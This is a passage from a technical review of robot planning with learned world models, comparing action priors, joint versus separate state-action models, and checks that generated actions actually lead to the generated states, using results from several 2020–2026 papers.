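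The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the guidance, because the new planner also generates much shorter pieces and chooses the length of its route. But short pieces alone don't explain the result, since another planner that divides the task but ignores the forbidden area succeeded in only 46% of episodes. Yang and colleagues warn that the clusters may not work for handling objects, where the same arm position can allow different movements depending on what the gripper holds.

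### Searching over the noise instead of the actions

A generative model turns random noise into actions, so a planner can also search over the noise and leave the generation process unchanged. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) does this with LeWAM, a world action model based on LeWM. A world action model generates future observations and actions together. In LeWAM, one transformer predicts the next latent state and proposes the next five actions.

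LeWAM draws a noise vector $\epsilon$ and converts it to actions in eight steps, with no further randomness. The actions are therefore a fixed function $g(\epsilon;\hat z)$ of the noise and the latent state. For a plan of five action blocks, the planner chooses $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_5$ and computes

$$a_h=g(\epsilon_h;\hat z_{h-1}),\qquad \hat z_h=f(\hat z_{h-1},a_h),$$

where $f$ is LeWAM's own dynamics prediction, which also uses earlier latent states. CEM then searches for noise that brings the last predicted state close to the goal. It evaluates 64 candidates in each of three rounds and keeps the best eight. The controller executes the first action block and plans again.

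CEM narrows its distribution as it searches, which causes a problem when it searches over noise vectors. In $A$ dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to $\sqrt A$, but the average of several good vectors is much shorter, and LeWAM was trained on few vectors that short. Hegde and colleagues therefore rescale every candidate to length $\sqrt A$ before converting it to actions, so the planner effectively searches only over directions.

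The table gives success rates in per cent on three simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each average covers five trained models.

| Task | LeWAM without search | Noise search | Noise search without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 94.0 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
| Can | 82.8 | 78.8 | 23.0 |
| Square | 80.4 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

The search helped on two tasks and may have hurt on Can, although the difference there is within the variation between trained models. Average success across the three tasks rose by only about two points. Rescaling matters more than the search itself, since planning without rescaling did worse than no planning on all three tasks.

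Hegde and colleagues also searched directly over actions with the same models and number of candidates, and average success over six tasks fell to between 3% and 8% for every model. This comes close to the test that is missing for the Trajectory Transformer, since only the source of the actions changes. Hegde and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that the planner exploits errors in the dynamics, but they don't compare predicted with real costs. On the three tasks in the table, an action sequence has 175 numbers, so 192 candidates are very few for a search that starts from random actions. LeWM's standard planner evaluates 9,000. The search over actions may therefore have failed because it never found a good plan, rather than because it exploited model errors.

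The noise search is also slow. Each action block takes eight passes through the transformer to generate and one more to predict its outcome, so searching 192 plans of five blocks takes 8,640 passes per decision, compared with eight for LeWAM without search. The planner also needs a goal, which Hegde and colleagues take from a recorded demonstration. All their tests are in simulation.

Searching the noise can still lead to unlikely actions. The probability that LeWAM generates an action from a given set equals the probability of drawing noise that produces one, so rare actions come from rare noise. Rescaling excludes noise vectors of unusual length, but not those with unusual directions. With 35 dimensions, as in the three tasks above, a random vector has about a one in 1.4 million chance of pointing within 45 degrees of a given direction. All vectors of the same length are equally likely,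 but CEM can concentrate its candidates in such a small region if the predicted cost is low there. Its first round only selects the best of 64 samples, but each later round draws from a distribution that has already moved towards low predicted cost. Three rounds can't move it very far, and Hegde and colleagues don't report any longer searches, so it's unclear whether the protection would last for 30 rounds.

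## Is it joint modelling that helps, or any learned action prior?

The Trajectory Transformer, Diffuser and LeWAM all draw the planner's candidate actions from a distribution learned from data, and the network that learns this distribution also learns to predict states. Janner and colleagues credit this joint modelling with keeping the search among familiar actions, but a learned action distribution would do that on its own, because the limit on how often a sampling planner chooses a rare plan doesn't depend on which network predicts the outcomes.

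Joint training could still help in other ways. Learning to predict both states and actions may give a network features that improve both predictions, and a model that generates states and actions together can learn which action goes with which outcome. To test whether these effects matter, experiments have to vary joint training and the action prior separately.

### Three ways to factorise a trajectory

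Let $a$ stand for the actions in a plan and $s$ for the states that follow them, starting from the current state $s_1$. The chain rule of probability gives

$$p(s,a\mid s_1)\;=\;\rho(a\mid s_1)\,p_d(s\mid s_1,a)\;=\;p(s\mid s_1)\,p(a\mid s_1,s).$$

On the left, one model generates states and actions together. In the middle, an action proposal $\rho$ supplies the actions and a dynamics model $p_d$ predicts the resulting states. On the right, one model plans the states, then an inverse-dynamics model infers the actions. With unlimited data and perfect training, all three would generate each plan with the same probability. In practice, they differ in what a planner can do with them and in where they must extrapolate.

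A joint diffusion model such as Diffuser lets the planner fix any part of the trajectory, for example the last state, and the model fills in the rest. It has to extrapolate when the fixed parts or a reward gradient require a combination that is rare in the data. Its training doesn't prepare it to predict the outcome of an arbitrary action sequence. The Trajectory Transformer can do this because it predicts an action and then the state that follows. It therefore computes the middle form one step at a time, using the same network to predict actions and states.

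With a separate proposal and dynamics model, the planner can evaluate any action sequence, including ones the proposal would never generate. This is useful for a new task, but it exposes the planner to model errors if the search moves away from the proposal. The dynamics model also has to extrapolate when the proposal gives rare actions too much probability.

In the form on the right, the planner never predicts the outcome of an action, so it doesn't make the usual out-of-distribution queries. The risk moves to the inverse-dynamics model, which usually receives only two successive states $(s_t,s_{t+1})$. Suppose the state plan has a car turning sharply at 110 km/h. No steering angle produces that transition, but the inverse-dynamics model still outputs an angle, quite possibly the largest the car allows. The system can then execute an unfamiliar action even though no search selected it.

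### A cloned policy and a separate model

*Model-Based Offline Planning* (2020), by Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, introduced MBOP, which uses the middle form. It trains three functions, each an ensemble of feed-forward networks that start from different random weights:

- a dynamics model that predicts the next state and the reward;
- a behaviour-cloned policy that proposes an action from the current state and the previous action;
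- a value function that estimates the return over a fixed number of further steps.

The cloned policy guides the sampling of trajectories, and the other two functions score them. MBOP, which predates the Trajectory Transformer, thus had a learned action prior but no joint model. It did worse than simply imitating the data on D4RL's medium and medium-replay locomotion datasets, averaging 33.1 against 41.9.

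*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) keeps MBOP's division into two models but changes the models and the planner. Its method, D-MPC, uses one diffusion model to propose a whole sequence of actions and another to predict the whole sequence of states that follows. The planner draws action sequences, predicts their outcomes, and scores them with a learned estimate of the return. Unlike CEM, it never alters the sequences it draws. It executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

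They also tested simpler versions on the same six locomotion datasets. The table gives the average scores, all with the new planner. A single-step model handles one time step at a time, and a multi-step model handles the whole sequence at once.

| Action proposal | Dynamics model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step diffusion | Single-step feed-forward network | 52.9 |
| Multi-step diffusion | Single-step feed-forward network | 57.1 |
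| Multi-step diffusion | Autoregressive transformer | 59.8 |
| Multi-step diffusion | Multi-step diffusion | 66.0 |

The first row is already almost 20 points above MBOP, with a similar kind of dynamics model. Both the proposal and the search changed, so their effects can't be separated, and either could matter. MBOP's cloned policy is deterministic, so each network gives one action per state, which may be a compromise between several recorded ones. Its search is a form of MPPI, which averages candidates. The average of two familiar actions can be unfamiliar, as with the walking robot whose data contain only left and right steps. A learned prior therefore helps only if it represents the recorded actions well and the planner keeps to them.

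The other rows show that the dynamics model matters too. With the feed-forward dynamics model, a better proposal added 4 points. With the better proposal, replacing the dynamics model added another 9. So errors in predicting outcomes still lower the score, even when all the candidates come from a learned distribution.

### Separate models against a joint one

D-MPC and Diffuser use the same type of generative model, and Zhou and colleagues gave D-MPC's two networks roughly the same total computation as Diffuser's single network. D-MPC averaged 66.0 across the six datasets and Diffuser averaged 63.8. D-MPC's lead comes entirely from the walker medium-replay dataset, and Diffuser averages about a point more on the other five.

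Even this small lead is doubtful, because the comparison uses the same low Diffuser score for medium hopper that Lee and colleagues used for their baseline. With the score that Janner and colleagues published, Diffuser would average 66.4, and the Trajectory Transformer averages about 67 on these datasets. The planners also differ, since D-MPC selects among finished samples instead of steering them. These scores are no evidence that learning the proposal and the dynamics in one network makes a planner better or worse.

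Separate models have a clearer advantage when the system changes. Zhou and colleagues trained D-MPC and Diffuser on medium walker data, then limited the torque at one foot joint to simulate a hardware defect. D-MPC's score fell from 76.2 to 22.7. Diffuser's fell from 72.9 to 25.9 according to the paper's text, though its table lists the original score as 79.6. They then used a D-MPC planner trained on the medium-replay data to record 100 episodes on the damaged robot, and retrained both methods on these recordings.

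Retraining only D-MPC's dynamics model, while leaving the proposal and the value estimate unchanged, raised its score to 30.7. Diffuser has no separate dynamics model, so retraining it meant retraining the whole network, and its score fell to 6.8. The recordings show correctly what the damaged robot does after each action, but the actions themselves are probably poor. A joint model learns to imitate those actions as well as predict their outcomes, whereas a separate dynamics model learns only to predict the outcomes.

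D-MPC recovered only about 15% of the performance it had lost, and the test covered one robot with one defect. Part of the remaining loss may come from the proposal, which still generates movements suited to an undamaged foot. The factorisation made no visible difference when the task changed. Zhou and colleagues replaced the reward with one for holding the walker's body at a chosen height, and both methods optimised it about equally well.

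With separate training, the dynamics model can learn from exploratory behaviour that covers many actions, good and bad, while the proposal learns from demonstrations. A joint model trained on both datasets would also give some probability to the exploratory actions. Separate training is attractive as protection against model exploitation because the dynamics model has data around the proposed actions as well as at them.

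### State plans with inferred actions

*What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* compared the left and right forms of the equation. The study trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models and chose the best configuration, in which a critic picks one of 50 unguided plans. It then changed one component at a time. In the separate version, the diffusion model plans only states, and an inverse-dynamics model infers the action to execute from the current state and the next planned one. In the joint version, the diffusion model generates states and actions together, and the controller executes the first generated action.

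The two versions performed about equally well on Maze2D, but inferring the actions was significantly better on AntMaze and on Kitchen, where a robot arm operates kitchen appliances. The paper suggests that a joint distribution is harder to learn when the action has many dimensions.

The number of action dimensions can't be the whole reason for the results on Kitchen and AntMaze, because it fits the paper's Adroit results poorly. The Adroit tasks use a simulated hand and arm with about 30 actuated degrees of freedom, compared with eight joints for the robot in AntMaze, so joint generation should do especially badly there. Yet it averaged 67.9 over eight datasets, close to the 69.5 for inferred actions. The two methods' scores differed widely on individual datasets, and neither method was consistently better. On data partly generated by a cloned policy, joint generation scored 15.2 at opening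 a door, against 1.5 for inferred actions, but only 2.6 at hammering a nail, against 11.9.

The design may also favour inferred actions, because settings such as the number of environment steps between planned states were chosen to suit the best configuration, which already used them. A joint model tuned on its own might have come closer to that configuration's performance.

These results provide little evidence about out-of-distribution queries. In both versions, the planner chooses among 50 samples from a learned distribution rather than searching freely over actions and predicting their outcomes, so both have some protection against exploiting errors in predicted outcomes. The difference in score could come from better state plans, better actions for the same plans, or better choices by the critic. The study does not measure how unfamiliar the executed actions were or how far the outcomes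 fell short of the plans. It does show that a planner can stay close to the data and perform well without generating actions jointly with states.

### Changing only the action space

*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the action prior more directly by comparing two versions of a latent world model that share the encoder and predictor architectures, the data, the planner and its settings. In both, CEM starts its search from a standard Gaussian. In one version it searches over raw actions, with each dimension scaled to mean zero and unit variance. In the other it searches over codes called skills, and a learned decoder turns each skill into four successive actions.

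The decoder belongs to a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress data into random codes and to reconstruct the data from them. Training works as follows:

1. An encoder receives four recorded actions and the latent state $z$ at which they begin, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over skills. Training draws a skill $l$ from it.
2. The decoder reconstructs the four actions from $l$ and $z$.
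3. The world model predicts the latent state after the four actions from $l$ and $z$, without seeing the actions themselves.
4. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls the encoder's distribution towards a standard Gaussian.

The fourth step makes the skills seen in training resemble the ones the planner will sample. Because the decoder also receives the state, the same skill can produce different movements in different states. If the planner samples raw actions at random for a four-legged robot, it sends unrelated commands to eight joints and the robot twitches. A randomly sampled skill decodes into a movement closer to a recorded step.

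Couso Coddou and colleagues give a bound that shows what the penalty controls. Let $e(l)$ be the model's error for skill $l$ in some state, with a maximum of $B$. Let $q$ be the distribution of skills that training produced in that state, and $\pi_0$ the planner's starting distribution. Moving from $q$ to $\pi_0$ changes the average of $e$ by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between them, which Pinsker's inequality limits in turn:

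$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{q}[e]+B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

With a divergence of 0.001 nats, the last term is about 2% of $B$. Above 2 nats it exceeds $B$, and the bound is uninformative. The bound also applies only to a single prediction, averaged over the first round of candidates, whereas a planner selects the candidate with the best predicted outcome and then refines its search.

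In AntMaze, the robot had to reach goals up to four maze cells away. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three world models with three training runs each.

| Distance to the goal | Raw actions | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 49 | 83 |
| Two cells | 0.4 | 38 |
| Three cells | 0 | 21 |
| Four cells | 0 | 6 |

At two cells, this is about four successes in 900 episodes, compared with about 340. Success averaged across PushT, Cube, TwoRoom and Reacher also rose, from 87% to 92% for goals 20 steps away and from 42% to 62% for goals 80 steps away. Of these four, only Reacher showed no gain from skills under CEM.

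### Why the skills help

Searching over skills also adds networks and training losses, which alone could have improved the world model. To check this, Couso Coddou and colleagues trained a version of LeWM with the same autoencoder and settings but without the divergence penalty. Its skills did no better than raw actions on Cube and clearly worse on the other three standard tasks. Starting CEM from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of these skills raised success at most to about the level of raw actions. The skills have to match the planner's distribution in each state, so correcting for the average over all states isn't enough.

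Both versions in this comparison train the autoencoder and the world model together, end to end, but only the one whose skills match the planner's starting distribution benefits, so joint training was not sufficient. It might still be necessary, since the comparison doesn't include an autoencoder trained beforehand and then frozen.

The prediction errors support the same explanation. On recorded actions, the three versions of LeWM were about equally accurate, and the one with matched skills was sometimes the worst. On the planner's first candidates, the versions with raw actions and unmatched skills had errors several times larger than on recorded actions. Errors grew less with matched skills, and were the lowest except on PushT beyond 40 steps. Matched skills therefore made the model more accurate on the candidates the planner drew, but not in general.

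It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from less model exploitation. Success on PushT improved even at distances where predictions did not, and Couso Coddou and colleagues suggest that skills may also help by focusing the search on recorded behaviour. In AntMaze, a search that starts from random actions might fail to find a walking movement even with a perfect model. Lutter and colleagues ran their planner in the simulator, and doing the same with the skill and raw-action searches would separate the two explanations. If the raw-action search failed there too, the failure would come from the search and not from model errors.

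The results also show the limit of a prior that only sets where the search starts. The simplest planner in the study draws one batch of skills and keeps the best. On TwoRoom at 80 steps, it reached 94% of the goals, against 69% for CEM over the same skills, so refining the search made the plans worse. CEM can move its distribution into regions where training produced few skills, and the divergence penalty doesn't restrain it there. The simpler planner avoids this because it selects only from the original distribution, as D-MPC does. Couso Coddou and colleagues propose keeping CEM's later rounds close to the prior as well.

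Skill-JEPA comes close to the controlled test that is missing for the Trajectory Transformer, but its world model predicts states from skills instead of generating states and actions as one sequence. The two versions it compares also use separately trained world models, because one takes raw actions as input and the other takes skills. Hegde and colleagues used a single trained model to compare searching over noise with searching over actions, but with only 192 candidates.

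### Generating actions and outcomes together

One experiment varies joint generation itself. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, train robot policies that also predict the truth of simple statements about the scene, called predicates, such as whether a barrier is open. They compare three designs:

- A joint model generates a sequence of actions and the predicted truth values in the same sample.
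- A multi-task model encodes the observation once, then generates actions and predicts truth values with two separate output networks.
- An action-only model generates actions, and a separately trained network predicts the truth values.

In their task PushBarrier, the robot presses a button to open a barrier and then pushes two blocks to their targets. The table gives the average highest reward over seven trials for two generative methods, diffusion and the related flow matching, each with two network architectures.

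| Generator | Action only | Multi-task | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, U-Net | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion, transformer | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Flow matching, U-Net | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Flow matching, transformer | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The joint model did best in all four settings, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.55 for the action-only model and 0.50 for the multi-task model. Its lead over the action-only model is about twice the standard error. But on two more realistic tasks with a robot arm, the action-only model earned more reward than the joint model in three of four settings, averaging 0.97 compared with 0.92. That difference is a little over twice its standard error. These standard errors cover variation between trials but not between training runs, so neither result is firm. Quartey and colleagues did not test the multi-task model on the robot-arm tasks.

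The multi-task model treats actions and outcomes as independent once the observation is known:

$$p(a,z\mid o)\approx p(a\mid o)\,p(z\mid o),$$

where $o$ is the observation and $z$ the predicted truth values. If the data contain two equally common ways to push a block, with different results, sampling both outputs independently pairs an action with the wrong result half the time. A proposal followed by a dynamics model doesn't have this problem, because the dynamics model receives the action as input. The experiment doesn't include that design, which is the main alternative to a joint model for planning.

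Mismatched pairs can't explain the differences in reward either, because the robot executes the generated actions in every design and no planner in this comparison selects among samples by their predicted outcomes. All three designs also learn from the same recorded actions, so if the joint model's advantage on PushBarrier is real, it must come from learning those actions better, perhaps because predicting outcomes teaches the network useful features. Without selection by predicted outcome, the experiment also can't show whether joint generation reduces model exploitation. In his thesis, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) reports the same results and cautions that generating actions and predictions together doesn't prove that the predictions match physical outcomes.

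### What to credit to the prior and what to joint training

The evidence that a learned action prior helps even without joint modelling is fairly strong. Skill-JEPA raised success by changing the source of the planner's candidates, and the gain disappeared when training did not match the skills to the planner's distribution. D-MPC learned its action proposal in a separate network and scored about as well as the two joint planners. MBOP's poor results don't contradict this, since its cloned policy was cruder and its search averaged the candidates.

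The evidence on joint training is weak and mixed. Joint training may have helped a policy learn PushBarrier and hurt performance on the robot-arm tasks. Generating actions jointly with states was no better than inferring them on Maze2D and worse on Kitchen and AntMaze. It also made Diffuser harder to adapt to a damaged robot. None of these experiments compares joint and separate models on the prediction gap or the rate of adversarial plans, so joint modelling could still reduce either one.

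A suitable test would compare one transformer trained on both states and actions with a pair of smaller transformers, one that proposes actions and one that predicts the dynamics. The pair would have the same total size as the joint model and train on the same data. Both planners would use the same beam search and the same rule for discarding unlikely actions. If the joint model had a smaller prediction gap at equal search strength, joint training would explain some of the improvement.

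For now, someone who already has a trained world model such as DINO-WM or LeWM has little reason to replace it with a joint model just to avoid unfamiliar actions. They could instead train an action proposal on the same recordings and restrict the planner to its samples.

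## Do the generated actions lead to the generated states?

Restricting a planner to samples from a joint model keeps its actions close to the training data, but those actions may not produce the states that the model generated with them. For example, some drivers in the training data may stay on the motorway while others take an exit. A joint model can combine the steering of the first group with the positions of the second. Both are realistic separately, but together they show a car reaching the exit ramp without turning.

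A perfectly trained joint model would never generate this sample, because the combination has zero probability in the data. A real model may occasionally generate such samples, and a planner that ranks samples by their generated states will tend to choose them. If the destination lies beyond the exit, the mismatched sample's predicted outcome is as good as a correct one's. If one sample in 100 is mismatched, a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one, and the car stays on the motorway if the planner chooses it.

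The risk that the actions don't lead to the states is greatest in models like Diffuser, which generate all the states and actions at once. The Trajectory Transformer and LeWAM's planner predict each state from actions they have already generated, so a wrong state is an ordinary prediction error.

### Predicted and executed cost

*Receding-Horizon Control via Drifting Models* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2026) derives a bound on the effect of such a mismatch. Its generator turns random noise, the current state and the weights of the cost function into a whole plan in a single step. Training moves the generator's output towards recorded trajectories, with more weight on those with low cost. The controller draws 64 plans, computes the cost of each from its generated states and actions, executes the first action of the lowest-cost plan and then plans again. It uses no dynamics model while planning.

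The cost of a plan with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ is

$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(s_t^\top Q\,s_t+a_t^\top R\,a_t\big)+s_H^\top Q\,s_H,$$

where $Q$ and $R$ contain the weights. Let $\hat s_t$ be the generated states, $s_t$ the states the system really reaches when it executes the actions, and $s_t^m$ the states that a separately learned dynamics model predicts for them. With $\|v\|_Q^2=v^\top Qv$, the proposition is

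$$\Big|\sqrt{J_{\text{real}}}-\sqrt{J_{\text{plan}}}\Big|\;\le\;\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{t=1}^H\|\hat s_t-s_t^m\|_Q^2\Big)^{1/2}}_{\rho}+\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{t=1}^H\|s_t-s_t^m\|_Q^2\Big)^{1/2}}_{e}.$$

The first term, $\rho$, is the consistency residual, which anyone with the learned model can compute before the system moves. The second term, $e$, is the model's error, which depends on the unknown real dynamics.

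In the proof, $J$ is the squared length of one long vector that lists all the weighted states and actions. The planned and executed vectors have the same starting state and actions, so they differ only in the later states. Their lengths can't differ by more than the length of their difference. That difference is the sum of two parts, the gap between the plan and the model's prediction and the gap between the model's prediction and the execution.

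The result assumes deterministic dynamics, a quadratic cost and a system that executes the whole plan without replanning. It also gives only an upper bound on the difference between square roots, so $\rho$ and $e$ don't add up exactly to the gap in cost.

For example, suppose an object on a line starts at position 2 and should reach 0, with all weights equal to 1. Each action is added to the object's position. A plan contains two actions of −0.5, but its generated positions are 1 and 0. These actions actually move the object to 1.5 and then 1. The learned model overestimates every movement by 10%, so it predicts 1.45 and 0.9. The planned cost is 5.5 and the real cost is 7.75. Since $\rho$ is 1.01 and $e$ is 0.11, the bound allows a real cost of up to 12.0. If the generator had produced the positions the model predicts, the planned cost would have been 7.4, $\rho$ would have been zero, and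 the bound would have been 8.0.

When $\rho$ is zero, the cost of the generated states equals the cost the learned model predicts. The planner can still choose a plan because a large $e$ makes its predicted cost too low. Consistent states therefore remove one source of error but do not prevent ordinary model exploitation.

### Training the generator to be consistent

Foffano and colleagues reduce $\rho$ during training. They fit a dynamics model to the recorded transitions and freeze it. They then unroll the model along the generated actions and penalise the squared distance between the states it predicts and the generated states.

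They tested this on the cart and pole by executing the chosen plan from start to finish. The table gives medians. The mismatch per step is measured against the true dynamics, and the excess cost is the real cost minus the planned cost, divided by the planned cost.

| Training | Mismatch per step | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency penalty | 0.114 | 141 |
| Penalty on single steps | 0.041 | 131 |
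| Penalty on the whole plan, weight 10 | 0.034 | 3.3 |
| Penalty on the whole plan, weight 100 | 0.035 | 0.085 |

The penalty on single steps compares each generated state with the model's prediction from the previous generated state. It hardly reduced the gap, because small mismatches grow from step to step in an unstable system. A plan can show the pole staying upright if each generated state moves it slightly back towards vertical, even though the actions wouldn't move it that way. Unrolling the model from the true starting state with the same actions shows that the pole would fall.

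The generator trained without the penalty still performed poorly when it replanned at every step. In 90% of cart-and-pole episodes, its control cost was more than twice that of a reference controller that had access to the true dynamics. With the penalty, the cost never exceeded twice the reference and was on average 6% above it. Results on a simulated quadrotor were almost the same.

Foffano and colleagues conclude that choosing the best-scoring of 64 samples favours plans that the system can't follow. But they report the mismatch between the generated states and the states the actions lead to only for chosen plans, so it is unclear how much of it comes from the selection and how much is present in every sample.

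They also ran CEM on the learned dynamics model used for the penalty. On the cart and pole, its cost was 87% higher than the reference. A weak search, with 256 samples and five rounds, is a more likely explanation than exploitation of the model, because CEM also did poorly on a simple mass attached to a spring, where the model was almost perfect. The model's squared one-step error there was only about $10^{-10}$, yet CEM's cost was 21% higher than the optimal controller's over 30 steps and 159% higher over 100.

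A consistency penalty can't replace selection for low cost. The generator trained with the penalty alone did worse than any other version on nearly every system, because a plan can be perfectly consistent and still achieve nothing.

### Consistency in world action models

World action models generate future camera images along with a robot's actions, usually from recent images and a written instruction. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao et al., 2026) studies one model of each of the two main designs. Cosmos-Policy generates the future images and the actions together. LingBot-VA generates the images first and then infers the actions that should lead to them.

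To measure consistency, they execute the generated actions and compare the real image that follows with the generated one:

$$c=\exp(-0.1\,d),$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference between the features of the two images. A perfect prediction scores 1. Because this score uses the real outcome, it reflects every reason why the prediction was wrong, whereas $\rho$ measures only disagreement with a learned model.

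The tests used 24 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator for Cosmos-Policy and 50 tasks for two-armed robots in RoboTwin 2.0 for LingBot-VA. After adjusting for differences between tasks, successful episodes had higher consistency than failed ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen success would score higher than a randomly chosen failure about 70% of the time for Cosmos-Policy and 76% for LingBot-VA.

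Ruan and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.88 for predicting success from consistency. These figures cover only tasks on which successes had higher average consistency than failures, so they overstate how well the score works in general. The larger values for LingBot-VA aren't evidence that inferring actions from images is the better design, since the two models ran on different robots and tasks.

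The association doesn't prove that mismatches cause the failures. A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations will tend to generate images of success. Whenever the robot drops an object, for any reason, those images are wrong and the consistency score falls.

On some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed episodes had higher consistency scores than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues trace this to what they call background collapse, in which the robot stalls and the model correctly predicts that almost nothing will change. Scores were lower when the scene changed more, with a correlation of −0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA. A planner that selected only for consistency could therefore choose plans in which the robot does nothing.

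They tried using consistency to choose among eight samples. In RoboCasa, they reset the simulator, executed each sample's actions and kept the sample whose generated image best matched the real outcome. Even with this information, success rose only from 66.6% to 68.0%. Picking the most consistent sample helps little if the samples are similar in quality or if the most predictable one isn't the most useful.

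A version that a real robot could use averages the eight generated images in feature space and picks the sample closest to the average. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% in RoboCasa and from 90.2% to 93.0% in RoboTwin, but with about 1,200 and 500 trials respectively, both gains could be due to chance. The method doesn't use the actions, so it can't detect when a sample's actions don't fit its images.

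Ruan and colleagues also tried executing a weighted average of the eight action sequences instead of one of them. Success fell to 64.9% in RoboCasa and 86.4% in RoboTwin, below the rates without any selection, which supports the earlier suspicion about planners that average candidates.

### Reading the motion from the generated images

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) compares the generated actions with the generated images before the robot moves. In one example, the images show a banana staying next to the gripper, but when the robot executes the actions, it pushes the banana away.

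Their method, WISE, draws four samples from an unchanged world action model and gives each three scores between 0 and 1:

- The consistency score uses an inverse-dynamics model to infer the robot's motion from the generated images. Half of the score is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average difference between inferred and generated actions in standard deviations. The other half is the share of steps on which the two agree about opening or closing the gripper.
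- The execution score falls if the commands exceed the robot's limits or change too abruptly.
- The progress score comes from Robometer, a separate model that judges from the last generated image how much of the task is complete.

The robot executes the actions from the sample with the highest total score, then plans again. The consistency score resembles the round-trip check for planners with free actions, but it tests images generated together with the actions rather than states predicted from those actions.

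The table gives success rates in per cent for two simulated benchmarks. RoboLab has only 50 episodes per method, while LIBERO has 2,000.

| Selection | RoboLab | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 6 | 75.1 |
| Closest to the average future | 18 | 75.9 |
| Progress score only | 20 | 77.4 |
| All three scores | 24 | 78.3 |

Selecting by the consistency score alone reached 16% on RoboLab. Adding the consistency and execution scores to the progress score gained two successes in 50 episodes on RoboLab and 0.9 points on LIBERO, about one standard error. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the progress and consistency scores together without the execution score, so the consistency score's own contribution is uncertain. Selection also made episodes take about three and a half times as long.

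Selecting by progress score alone picks the sample with the best imagined outcome, which should favour samples whose actions don't lead to their generated states. It still improved success on both benchmarks. But there is little chance of finding a bad mismatch among four samples, so this doesn't show that selecting this way would be safe with hundreds.

The consistency score also checks only the robot's motion. If the images show the gripper lifting a cup and the generated actions fit that movement, the sample scores well even if the cup would slip. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within a sample doesn't guarantee that the real scene will change as the images show.

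### Training through a trajectory optimisation

*Joint World Action Models Through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses training to address the mismatch between generated actions and states, and also changes how the controller ranks its samples. Its method, WATO, starts with a joint model trained to imitate recorded trajectories. This model takes the features of the current image and the goal and generates five action blocks and the five latent states that should follow. A frozen LeWM supplies the dynamics.

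Let $\tilde A$ and $\tilde Z$ be the generated actions and states, $Z(A)$ the states that LeWM predicts for actions $A$, and $C(A)$ the predicted distance to the goal. Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate $\tilde A$ and $\tilde Z$.
2. Use an optimiser to find nearby actions with a lower predicted cost,

$$A^*=\arg\min_A\; C(A)+\lambda_A\,d_A(A,\tilde A)+\lambda_Z\,d_Z\big(Z(A),\tilde Z\big),$$

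where $d_A$ and $d_Z$ are mean squared distances.

3. Calculate how $C(A^*)$ would change if the generated actions or states changed slightly.
4. Adjust the generator to lower $C(A^*)$, while continuing to train it to imitate the data.

The states in the optimised plan always come from LeWM, so they are consistent with the model. The generated states influence the result only by suggesting where to go. At deployment, the controller skips the optimisation. It generates eight samples, has LeWM predict the outcome of each action sequence, and executes the actions with the lowest predicted cost. It ignores the generated states when ranking, so a sample can't rank first merely by including states that its actions don't lead to.

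The table gives average success over seven simulated tasks, with 400 tests per task. Every version ranks eight samples with LeWM.

| Training of the joint model | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.9 |
| Also lower the predicted cost of the generated actions | 85.7 |
| Also match the generated states to LeWM's predictions | 87.4 |
| Imitate the optimised plans instead | 88.0 |
| WATO | 91.7 |

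About half of the gain comes from training the generator to lower the predicted cost. To test whether the generated states also help, Kim and Sreenath replaced them in the optimisation with LeWM's predictions for the generated actions, and success fell from 91.7% to 87.9%. The generated states therefore seem to help, even though the controller never uses them for ranking.

Kim and Sreenath's results also add to the limited evidence on joint training. The imitation-only joint model averaged 79.9%, compared with 69.3% for a similar model that generates only actions, and it did better on all seven tasks. The comparison isolates the effect of joint training only if LeWM ranked both models' samples, and they state this explicitly only for the joint model. They say it is still an open question when joint generation improves on an equally expressive action-only policy.

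### Does ranking with a world model bring exploitation back?

Ranking with LeWM replaces errors in the generated states with errors in LeWM's predictions, so the planner can again choose a plan whose predicted cost is too low. If the predicted cost of each of the eight sampled plans is within $\epsilon$ of its real cost, the chosen plan's real cost is at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest real cost among them. Kim and Sreenath include this term in their bound but don't measure $\epsilon$.

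Ranking only eight samples can't make any plan more than eight times as likely as it is under the generator, so it can do only limited damage, whereas CEM has no such limit. Success rose from 88.7% with a single sample, which involves no ranking, to 91.7% with eight, and sixteen brought little further improvement. Over this range, there was no sign of a larger search making plans worse.

With the same LeWM models, CEM averaged 65.0% and a gradient-based planner averaged 76.7%. Neither planner starts from learned actions, so these lower rates could again be due to weak search as well as model exploitation.

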